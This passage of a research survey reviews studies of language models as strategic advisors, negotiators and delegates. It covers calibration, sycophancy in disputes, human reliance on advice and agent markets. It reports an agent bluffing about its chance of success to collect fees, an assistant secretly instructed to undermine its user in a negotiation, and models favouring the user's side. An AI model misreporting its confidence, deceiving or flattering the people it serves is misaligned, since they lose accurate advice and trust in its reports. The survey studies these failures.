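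On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The opponent was a simple program with a fixed policy. Joshi looked at captures where the model had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal. If the model were well calibrated, at least half of those pieces would be royal.

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | Rate | 95% interval |
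|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with room for longer reasoning | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5% to 78.5% |

Only Flash-Lite had enough games for a full analysis. In the first of two batches, its Brier score over all captures was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 scored by giving every remaining enemy piece the same chance of being royal. The equal guess does well because most captured pieces are not royal and it never gives any of them a high probability. Giving a non-royal piece a one-in-sixteen chance adds only 0.004 to the sum of squared errors, while giving it a 70% chance adds 0.49.

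The task was very hard, and perhaps impossible. Even Joshi's tracking program, which had full access to the game's internal state, could not reliably beat the equal guess, partly because the opponent transferred royal status at nearly random times. Flash-Lite's mistake was therefore to claim knowledge that perhaps nobody could have had. A good advisor would have said that the royal piece could be almost anywhere and chosen a move on other grounds.

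Flash-Lite was also the worst of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, so its result is a poor guide to other models. Joshi argues that the failure is specific to hidden information, because over 98% of the model's excess Brier score came from the high-confidence captures. But the Brier score squares errors, which gives large ones most of the weight, so a generally overconfident model could show the same pattern. The other models did better, but there were so few captures that only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear.

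Judging a model only by whether it wins can miss this kind of error. In one game, the model gave one square a 70% chance of holding the royal piece, a second square a 20% chance, and a third no chance. It captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, the piece turned out to be royal, and the model won. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's actions can fail to match its beliefs in other games too.

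### How overconfidence prevents a settlement

Overconfidence on both sides can prevent a deal that would help both. Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100 and each side would spend 20 on a trial. A plaintiff who expects to win with probability p should refuse any offer below 100p − 20, the expected value of a trial. A defendant who expects to win with probability q should refuse to pay more than 100(1 − q) + 20, the expected cost of a trial.

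Suppose each side's advisor gives it a 72.9% chance of winning, the debaters' average opening confidence. The plaintiff needs at least 72.9 − 20 = 52.9 to settle, but the defendant will offer at most 27.1 + 20 = 47.1, so they cannot reach a settlement.

| Each side's stated chance of winning | The plaintiff needs at least | The defendant offers at most | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
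| 70% | 50 | 50 | 50 only |
| 72.9% | 52.9 | 47.1 | None |
| 83.3% | 63.3 | 36.7 | None |

If the true chance is 50%, a trial on average leaves the plaintiff with 30 and costs the defendant 70. Settling for 50 would make each 20 better off. Research Features' *Glass half full* calls this explanation of failed settlements the "mutual optimism" model, which is older than language models.

A settlement is possible only if p + q is at most 1 plus the ratio of the two sides' total costs to the amount in dispute. In this example, the limit is 1.4. When a trial is more expensive, the two sides can be more overconfident and still settle. If each side's costs were only 5, the limit would be 1.1, and stated chances of 56% each would prevent a deal. The calculation assumes that both sides care only about their average result. People who dislike risk will accept somewhat worse terms to avoid a trial.

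If only one side is overconfident, however, that side can get a better settlement. Suppose the plaintiff's advisor estimates a 50% chance of winning for its client, and the defendant's advisor estimates 72.9% for its own. The two sides could then settle for any amount from 30 to 47.1. If they split the difference, the defendant pays about 38.6, instead of the 50 it would pay if both advisors estimated 50%. The defendant gains because it really would go to court rather than pay more than 47.1. A user may therefore do well with an overconfident advisor until the other side gets one too.

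The debate figures come from arguments about policy, so an advisor in a real lawsuit might state a different level of confidence. Court records suggest that high confidence is seldom justified in litigation. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), a model used documents filed before each case ended to predict a win, a loss or a settlement. It was right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, its forecasts were highly reliable, but it could do so for only about 5% of documents.

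Both parties to a dispute could get conflicting advice from the same model. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote full accounts from both parties to 60 disputes, such as quarrels between roommates or over an inheritance. They asked each model to take a side, varying which account the prompt labelled as the user's own. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both favoured the user's side on average, and Qwen did so in all 60 disputes. The experiment did not measure how the models estimated each side's chances in court.

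### Confidence chosen to win business

The overconfidence described so far could be an honest error, but an advisor may also claim that it will succeed when it knows it will probably fail, because the claim brings in work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this case with an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not the agent succeeds.

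The model has two rounds and makes these assumptions:

- The agent privately learns its exact chance of success, which is either high or low, and then reports one of the two to the user.
- Some agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees. Some are also more able than others, so they have a high chance of success more often.
- The user does not know which kind of agent this is, but updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and does what pays best in the current round.
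- The user finds out whether the agent would have succeeded only by delegating.

In the experiments, success is worth 1, the fee is 0.1, and doing the task alone always works, but the effort reduces the payoff by 0.5. The agent's chance of success is 85% or 15%.

| | Agent's chance is 85% | Agent's chance is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| User delegates | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| User does the task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

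A well-informed user would delegate only the 85% tasks, which gain the user 0.25 each. Each 15% task that the agent gets by bluffing loses the user 0.45.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium, except where the report does not affect what the agent earns. If the user believed every report, a failure after a reported 85% chance of success would look like bad luck, since honest agents who report 85% fail 15% of the time. The agent could therefore bluff and collect the fee without harming its reputation for honesty.

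How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. If the user delegates only after a high report, an agent always claims an 85% chance of success when its reputation would survive a failure or when it cares enough about the current fee. A more patient agent with a fragile reputation sometimes bluffs. An agent may also hide a high chance of success, but only when the user thinks most agents are strategic.

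The researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model. They told the model it was a strategic, high-ability agent, gave it its true chance of success and asked it to maximise its fees. When its chance was 15%, it bluffed by reporting 85% on 56% of the tasks. When its chance was 85%, it reported this correctly 98% of the time. In cases where the theory predicts that the agent will always bluff, the model bluffed only 72% of the time, because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The instructions invited bluffing, so the result does not show how often a model would bluff without them.

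The researchers then replaced the stated chances with real mathematics questions. Outside the game, the model's average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy was 72.6%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points. The model's confidence reports also became less informative, as the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

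The researchers calculate that a user who took the agent's reports at face value in the first experiment would lose 68% of the possible gain from delegation because of its bluffing. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could avoid less than a third of that loss. The rest is unavoidable because the agent gives the same report for both good and bad tasks. The calculation represents the user with a formula and does not test how real people respond to stated confidence.

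Rewarding the agent only when it succeeds would not be enough to stop the bluffing. With a reward of 0.1 for success, it would still gain an average of 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 from a task with a 15% chance of success. If each failure also carried a penalty of 0.15, the agent would lose an average of 0.1125 on that task but still gain 0.0625 on one with an 85% chance. It would then gain only from tasks with a chance of success above 60%, the same threshold at which delegation starts to benefit the user.

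### Causes and remedies

Training may be one cause of overconfidence. People rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training steers the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues, cited both by Joshi and by Prasad and Nguyen, found that reward models give higher scores to confident statements regardless of the quality of the answer. This could explain the chess and debate results, but neither study tested it. Prasad and Nguyen also suggest that training text contains too few examples of failure and doubt.

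A model's internal numbers can hold better information than its words, as in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe that read those numbers was well calibrated, while the same models' stated confidence was systematically too high. Part of the overconfidence therefore comes from how a model turns what it has computed into a stated probability.

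One simple remedy is to ask the model how it could lose. When Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters to consider why the opponent might win as well as why they themselves would, confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67% to 70%, instead of by 10 or 11. The debaters' final confidence was still 20 points too high.

Adversarial review asks a second agent to look for faults. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks in February 2026. An agent wrote a change to a program, and a reviewer built on the same model estimated the chance that the change worked. Ordinary reviewers rated 72% of the failed changes as at least 70% likely to work. When the prompt told reviewers to look for bugs first, they gave ratings that high to 45% of the failed changes.

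| Model | Changes that worked | Ordinary reviewer's average estimate | Drop under adversarial review, working changes | Drop under adversarial review, failed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2 Codex, the bug hunt lowered all estimates about equally, so it did not help the reviewer tell good changes from bad ones. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failed changes, as they should, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The adversarial review cost $0.52 per task and the ordinary one $0.23.

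Coding is not a strategic setting, because a program passes or fails tests that nobody changes in response to the code. A reviewer of strategic advice would have to look for the opponent's best replies, a task the study did not test.

Another remedy is to adjust a model's stated confidence to match past success rates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 1 point, compared with 30 points under adversarial review. But its original estimates barely separated working changes from failed ones, so most of the corrected estimates would be close to 35%. Correction also requires a record of outcomes, which a law firm with hundreds of finished cases may have but a person with a single dispute does not. Discarding every answer below 90% confidence made GPT-6 Luna's wrong legal answers much rarer, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to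 find that threshold.

Having several copies of a model debate a question can make their confidence a worse guide to whether the answer is right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this with Qwen on one set of hard questions. When Qwen checked its own work alone, its confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After a debate among copies, the difference was only 1.4 points.

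Hiding which side the user is on helps a model judge a dispute fairly. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to favour the user, it overcorrected and favoured the other party. A better method was to give the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and show the first model the copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 79% of the time, which greatly reduced the bias, though it was more likely to follow verdicts that favoured the user. Someone who wants a frank opinion can skip the first model and describe both sides in neutral terms in a new conversation.

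## What people do with the advice

An advisor or a coach leaves the decision to the user, so even good advice has no effect if the user ignores it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on advice appropriately when they can tell whether it is correct and follow it only if it is.

In a strategic setting, it can be hard to tell whether someone was wrong to reject advice. If a model advises Lucy to claim 3 in the traveler's dilemma and she claims 2 instead, she may be ignoring good advice, or she may know something about Pete that she didn't tell the model. A low acceptance rate therefore does not prove under-reliance. Comparing the results people get with and without advice is more informative.

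### Move and message advice in Diplomacy

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested an advisor called Pholus, built from Meta's Cicero. Pholus showed Cicero's moves and messages to a human player as suggestions and revised them each time the player sent a message. Forty-one people played in twelve games of Diplomacy, with two to five people in each. Some were veterans from online Diplomacy sites and tournaments, and others had never played. Cicero also competed as a player and won eight of the games.

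Every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player move advice, message advice (whom to write to and what to say), both, or neither.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

A player can turn down a set of moves and still give some of the same orders, so Gu and colleagues also measured the overlap between the two:

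agreement = number of the player's orders that match the advice ÷ number of the player's orders

At the start of a turn, novices gave 80% of the suggested orders on average, and 46% of their sets of orders matched the advice completely. By the end of the turn, agreement had fallen by 10% and complete matches by 8%, so the novices were not following blindly. High agreement also does not prove that the advice changed their play. Pholus took the player's own messages and draft moves into account, so some of its advice may have reflected what the player already planned to do.

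The researchers used a linear regression to relate advice to the number of supply centres each player gained or lost in a turn, controlling for the player's country and experience and how far the game had progressed. Having no advice had a coefficient of about −0.05, equivalent to losing one supply centre every twenty turns. The coefficient was slightly positive for move advice, largest for move and message advice together, and negative for message advice alone.

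These effects are small. Random assignment makes them better evidence than a comparison between people who chose to take advice and people who did not, but the turns are not independent. A player without advice this turn may still hold a strong position that advice helped to create last turn, which would hide part of the benefit. The poor result for message advice alone fits the earlier finding that Cicero wins mainly through its moves and is less persuasive than human players.

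The novices' results were more striking, though they come from only five games. Novices received both kinds of advice in those games, and only one player was eliminated, compared with the typical three or four. In the other four games, the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with.

Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even a player who does not follow it. In one game, a player running Austria was considering an attack that relied on help from Italy and Russia. Pholus suggested a defensive opening instead. The player combined the two ideas, allying with Italy against Turkey and holding back a unit in case Russia attacked. Measuring only how often players accept advice would miss most of this influence.

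Sometimes a player did well by ignoring the advice. In another game, Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested replies that deflected the blame. Italy's player instead left Russia alone, asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and kept the city.

Pholus also gave some players advice that worked against their own plans. When a player showed interest in an alliance, it might recommend moves hostile to the intended ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served Cicero's own intentions, which come from moves that were best for a single player in its training data. A player willing to give up a little now for a lasting partnership has a different goal from the one behind such advice, and is right to reject it.

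### Bargaining with an advisor, a coach or a delegate

In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues published in February 2026, 243 people played in groups of three. Each person played one game with access to an AI advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts written for the game, filled all three roles. On each turn, a player could use the AI or act alone.

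The players traded coloured chips whose values differed from person to person, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program chose one of them at random. The game ended after nine turns.

Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to the proposer and 25 cents to the other player, while a green chip is worth 30 cents to both. If the proposer trades seven red chips for three green ones, the proposer gains 3 × 30 − 7 × 10 = 20 cents and the other player gains 7 × 25 − 3 × 30 = 85 cents, for a joint surplus of $1.05. Swapping one red chip for one green one would cost the other player 5 cents, even though it looks fairer. In an earlier study of the same game, people tended to make cautious trades and one-for-one swaps, and groups without AI reached 53.7%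 of the largest possible surplus.

Zhu and colleagues used those groups as their baseline. The table shows how access to each kind of help changed a group's share of the possible surplus, and what players said they would choose if they played again.

| Access to | Change in the share of possible surplus | p-value | p-value after correction | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 0.888 | 1.000 | 44.0% |
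| Coach | +2.6 points | 0.506 | 1.000 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.033 | 0.100 | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% would have preferred no AI. People who chose the advisor often said they liked keeping control. The most popular kind of help brought the smallest gain, but the evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak.

A p-value of 0.033 means that a difference at least this large would appear 3.3% of the time if the delegate had no effect. With three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The correction Zhu and colleagues applied multiplies the smallest p-value by three, which raises it to 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold.

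Another weakness is that the baseline comes from 72 groups in the earlier study. Recruitment, pay and the interface were the same, but the participants may have differed in other ways. The 7.8-point gap between the delegate and the advisor does not depend on that baseline, but the main tests compared each kind of help only with the earlier groups.

The delegate's result is also surprisingly high. Added to the baseline, it comes to 62.1% of the possible surplus, compared with 59.5% for all-AI groups in simulations, even though people let the delegate make only about half of their offers. The estimates are uncertain enough that this could be chance. If it isn't, something besides the AI's offers must have helped.

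### Did people filter out good offers?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". In their account, the AI proposed better trades than people did, but users of the advisor and the coach ignored many of its suggestions or made them more cautious. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

The players sometimes treated the suggestions this way. They sent 70.6% of the advisor's offers unaltered, and when they edited one, they made the trade smaller more often than larger (49.1% against 37.1%). The coach had less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed their offer after hearing from it. When deciding whether to accept somebody else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

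This filtering does not explain much of the difference in results, however. The table shows the average joint surplus from each accepted trade.

| | Offers made with AI | Offers made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach games | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate games | 3.29 | 3.11 |

The large difference between advisor and delegate games is in the offers people made by themselves. If those offers had been as good in advisor games as in delegate games, about 85% of the gap in surplus per trade would have disappeared. Offers made with the advisor were nearly as good as the delegate's, and almost the same number were accepted (158 and 160), which suggests that users did not make the advisor's offers much worse. People also did not bypass the advisor more often, using it for 54.9% of their offers and the delegate for 48.5%.

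Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bold offers improved everybody else's. But players in advisor games saw about as many successful AI offers, of similar quality, and their own offers did not improve. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may instead have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control. This would raise the average for unassisted offers even if the delegate's offers had no influence. It could not raise a group's total, though, because the researchers assigned the kinds of help at random. If the total did rise, the cause is still unclear.

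Timing may have put the advisor at a disadvantage. Gemini took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, and players had 60 seconds to make an offer. In that time, a user of the advisor had to wait for the suggestion, read it, judge it and perhaps rewrite it, while the delegate acted without review. Zhu and colleagues think the delay discouraged people from using the advisor and the coach. The advisor still had the highest rate of use for offers, so the delay may have done more harm by shortening the time for review than by discouraging use. An experiment that paused the clock while the model worked would separate the effect of human judgment from that of time pressure.

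Cautious offers may also have a benefit that this game could not measure. An even swap can show goodwill, which helps when people deal with each other for years, but these players were strangers and the game lasted only nine turns.

The other players did not know who was using AI, which may have helped the delegate. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could make a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all 2,234 participants were people. In mixed groups, those labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave the "human" an average of 3.33 points and the "AI" 2.39.

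Telling players that the AI was acting for a person did not clearly reduce the penalty. In Zhu and colleagues' game, access to the delegate raised an individual's surplus by about 16%, though that estimate is uncertain. A penalty as large as the one Godazgar and colleagues found could cancel such a gain, but the two games differ, so the comparison is rough.

### Liking an advisor without following it

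In other settings too, people's preference for an advisor is a poor guide to its effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which about 420 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

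People rated the AI advisor as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study does not rule out a modest effect. In the comparison between the AI group and the group without advice, the results were only 2.4 times as likely if advice had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested.

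Donations may have been similar partly because the advisors recommended similar amounts. When they named a figure, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisors £35.90. The AI had adapted to the people it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. The AI also endorsed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. People who found their advisor more agreeable also found it less manipulative.

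The adaptation would also matter in a strategic game, where other players, unlike a charity receiving a donation, may respond to the user's choice and gain from a mistake. If a seller mentions a planned price of $90 and the model calls it sensible, the model may only be repeating the seller's own judgment. If the seller then charges $90, a researcher would record that they had followed the advice, even though it had changed nothing.

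Researchers can measure influence more cleanly by randomly giving similar people different recommendations and comparing their decisions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 South Korean employees who were dividing a hypothetical pension among eleven products. The employees gave the advice some weight but kept much of their original plan. About 37% of the difference between an aggressive and a conservative AI recommendation carried through to the final portfolios. For example, if two recommendations differed by 50 percentage points in the share to put into risky funds, the final choices would differ by about 18 points.

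### Rejecting good advice

People can do worse by keeping to their own plan when the advice is better. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) tested this with rock-paper-scissors in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. The advisor was a pattern-finding program from a programming contest, not a language model. As an opponent over 50 rounds, it had beaten 59.7% of the participants and lost to 33.5%.

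Eighty-eight people then played 50 rounds with the program's help against people who had no advisor. In each round they chose a move, saw the program's recommendation and decided whether to switch. When the recommendation differed from their own choice, they rejected it 50.2% of the time. They won 47.7% of the 50-round matches and lost 50%, so they did about as well as their opponents.

Always accepting the advice would have raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the expected score over 50 rounds would have risen from about 47.8 to 52.3. The participants averaged 50.1, so they captured only about half of the possible benefit.

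They also judged the program more strictly than themselves. After accepting advice, they rejected the next recommendation 21.1% of the time if they had won, 28.1% if they had drawn and 33.4% if they had lost. After rejecting advice, they rejected the next recommendation about as often if they had drawn (56.3%) as if they had won (55.2%), and less often if they had lost (39.9%).

The players would have had trouble learning how good the program was. At these odds, luck typically moves a 50-round score up or down by about 5.7 points, which is more than the 4.5 points the advice was worth, so a player who followed every recommendation could still score lower than one who ignored them all. People who get advice about prices or negotiations have the same problem, usually with far fewer than 50 rounds to learn from.

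Delayed results make learning harder still. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a small naval force in games of up to seven minutes. One AI program advised them on defence and another on attack, though neither was a language model. In some games, both programs had received little training. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong advisor and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

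### Following bad advice

There is less direct evidence of people following bad strategic advice from a language model. For a master's thesis, *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, Voo (2025) had 43 people act out a corporate negotiation. In one condition, both negotiators had help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one negotiator's assistant had secretly been instructed to undermine them. The undermined participants did significantly worse and consistently failed to notice the deception. The experiment was very small, and it tested an assistant told to deceive, which is a different problem from one that gives bad advice by mistake.

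Larger experiments have used questions with known answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice almost never said "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. The share of people saying it fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer somewhat better, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

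Feedback helps more, within limits. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the right answers learned to rely less on an unhelpful model, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. Its influence was indistinguishable from chance, at 21%, only when people had been very confident and had learned that the model was unhelpful. People who ask for strategic advice are usually unsure and seldom find out what the right answer was.

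These results are consistent with the stubbornness of the rock-paper-scissors players, who chose a move before seeing any advice and had an opinion to defend. Diplomacy veterans likewise accepted far less advice than novices. People seem most likely to rely too much on advice when they have no view of their own, and too little when they have a firm one, although no single experiment has tested this across strategic games.

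### When a human check pays

A person who reviews every recommendation will reject some bad advice and some good advice. Compared with always following the model, the review improves the average result only if

B × L > A × G

Here B is the share of all recommendations that are bad and that the person rejects, and L is the average loss the person avoids by rejecting one. A is the share of all recommendations that are good and that the person rejects, and G is the average gain the person gives up by rejecting one.

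*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports on a non-strategic task in which the AI was right 75% of the time. People rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. Reviewing the advice would therefore have helped overall only if following a piece of bad advice did more than twice as much harm as following a piece of good advice did good (20.8 ÷ 9.7 = 2.1).

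Making people trust the advice more does not solve this, because they may also follow bad advice more often. The table compares two interfaces from that experiment with a study of reasoning puzzles described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| A plainer interface | 67.8% | 56.2% |
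| A richer interface | 77.4% | 64.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, after opening the chatbot | Over 90% | About 80% |

In every row, people followed correct advice only 10 to 13 points more often than incorrect advice. The richer interface mainly raised both rates.

Review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the model does not. The Diplomacy player in Warsaw could count on a neighbour's help, and a player who wants a lasting alliance knows that a surprise attack on the ally is a mistake, however many supply centres it would gain. Similarly, a manager may know that a supplier bears a grudge. When the reviewer has no such knowledge and the model has a good record in the same kind of game, as in rock-paper-scissors, a reviewer who rejects its advice mostly loses the benefit.

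Review is also more worthwhile when the possible losses are large. A person whose objections are usually wrong may still be worth consulting if one of them prevents a ruinous contract. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that a reviewer needs time, information and a reason to disagree, and otherwise just approves whatever is proposed. Zhu and colleagues propose letting a delegate act by itself unless the user objects within a set period. The user could then avoid routine editing and still stop a serious mistake, but would save little effort if they felt obliged to check every action.

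Whether a human check improves results also depends on whose results count. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep the power to overrule it. Earlier experiments that imposed an algorithm had found that it could raise prices. When people could decline or overrule it, the potential for higher prices was much smaller, and in some cases prices fell. Sellers who were reluctant to follow the algorithm could lose profit, but their customers paid less.

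## Letting the model act: bargaining for people and directing other agents

When a model acts as a delegate, nobody reviews its individual choices, so a bad one takes effect at once. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of an agent buying an iPhone for someone who hoped to spend $500. The phone typically cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The buyer could have rejected that price if the model had only recommended it.

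### Directing agents that are still learning

A model can also give orders to other software. Siedler and Gemp, in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (March 2025), had a language model direct three simulated firefighting planes. A program flew the planes and learned by trial and error. It earned a large reward for putting out a burning tree and small ones for collecting water or wetting trees that had not caught fire, and it paid a penalty for leaving the map. The language model could temporarily override the program, as follows:

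1. A controller wrote an instruction. One controller always told the planes to fly to their closest fire. The other was a language model standing in for a human commander, and it wrote its own strategy for putting out all the fires.
2. A language model called the mediator turned the instruction into a target location for each plane.
3. Software steered the plane to its target, replacing the moves that the learning program would have made. The plane kept any water on board until it arrived.
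4. The learning program then took over again. The mediator could issue a new task every 300 steps, or about ten times in a run of 3,000 steps.
5. The learning program trained on everything that happened, including the moves it had not chosen.

Siedler and Gemp ran ten trials of each version, with two small models as mediators.

| Mediator | Instruction | Total reward | Reward for putting out trees |
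|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 | 1.2 |
| Pharia 1 (7B) | Closest fire | 438 | 13.8 |
| Pharia 1 (7B) | Free-form strategy | 372 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Closest fire | 376 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Free-form strategy | 331 | 6.7 |

Any guidance was better than none. The fixed rule beat the free-form strategy on both measures, although the paper's abstract ranks the free-form strategy higher. The planes therefore gained most from an instruction that required no strategic judgment, and ordinary software could find the closest fire without a language model.

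The planes earned these rewards while the mediator was still intervening, so the table does not show how well they would fly alone. The paper gives two very different estimates of how long the mediator was in control, about 200 of every 300 steps in one passage and about 290 in another.

The design has no safeguard against a wrong instruction. If the mediator misreads a coordinate and sends a plane full of water to the wrong side of the island, the learning program cannot override the instruction, even if it has already learned to fight the fire directly below. The plane flies on until it arrives or gets a new task, which could take a tenth of the run. The three planes share one learning program, so the detour also affects the training of the other two. Low rewards may train the program to avoid such detours, but it cannot use that training while the mediator is overriding it. Siedler and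 Gemp warn that biased interventions could cause harmful behaviour and call for rigorous testing in controlled settings.

An opponent, unlike a fire, would adapt to the planes' habits. Someone who knew that the planes always flew to the closest fire could light a small one as a decoy.

### Buying and selling for colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, their prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

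Those figures come from a market in which Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, represented everyone. Anthropic also ran three markets with the same people and goods, but the deals in these did not count. One used only Opus, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
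|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The price estimates come from 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. The average price was $20.05, so using the weaker model cost sellers about 13% of that and buyers about 12%. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

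The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Haiku overpaid for the same item, so the two groups of deals probably also involved different goods.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

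These participants had an advantage over real customers because they saw the results of all four markets side by side. But the losses were only a few dollars per item, and people may reasonably have cared more about which goods they got. The traders were also volunteers dealing with colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive.

One employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste, but he would have declined the purchase if asked. A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), measured how much an agent learns about its principal from a five-minute chat. Employees in six offices ranked ten books, and their agents tried to predict the rankings. Given any two of the books, agents were right 61% of the time about which one their principal preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this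 surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it also concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Project Deal had produced a similar result. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect from the aggressive instructions.

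### Fifteen thousand negotiations between models

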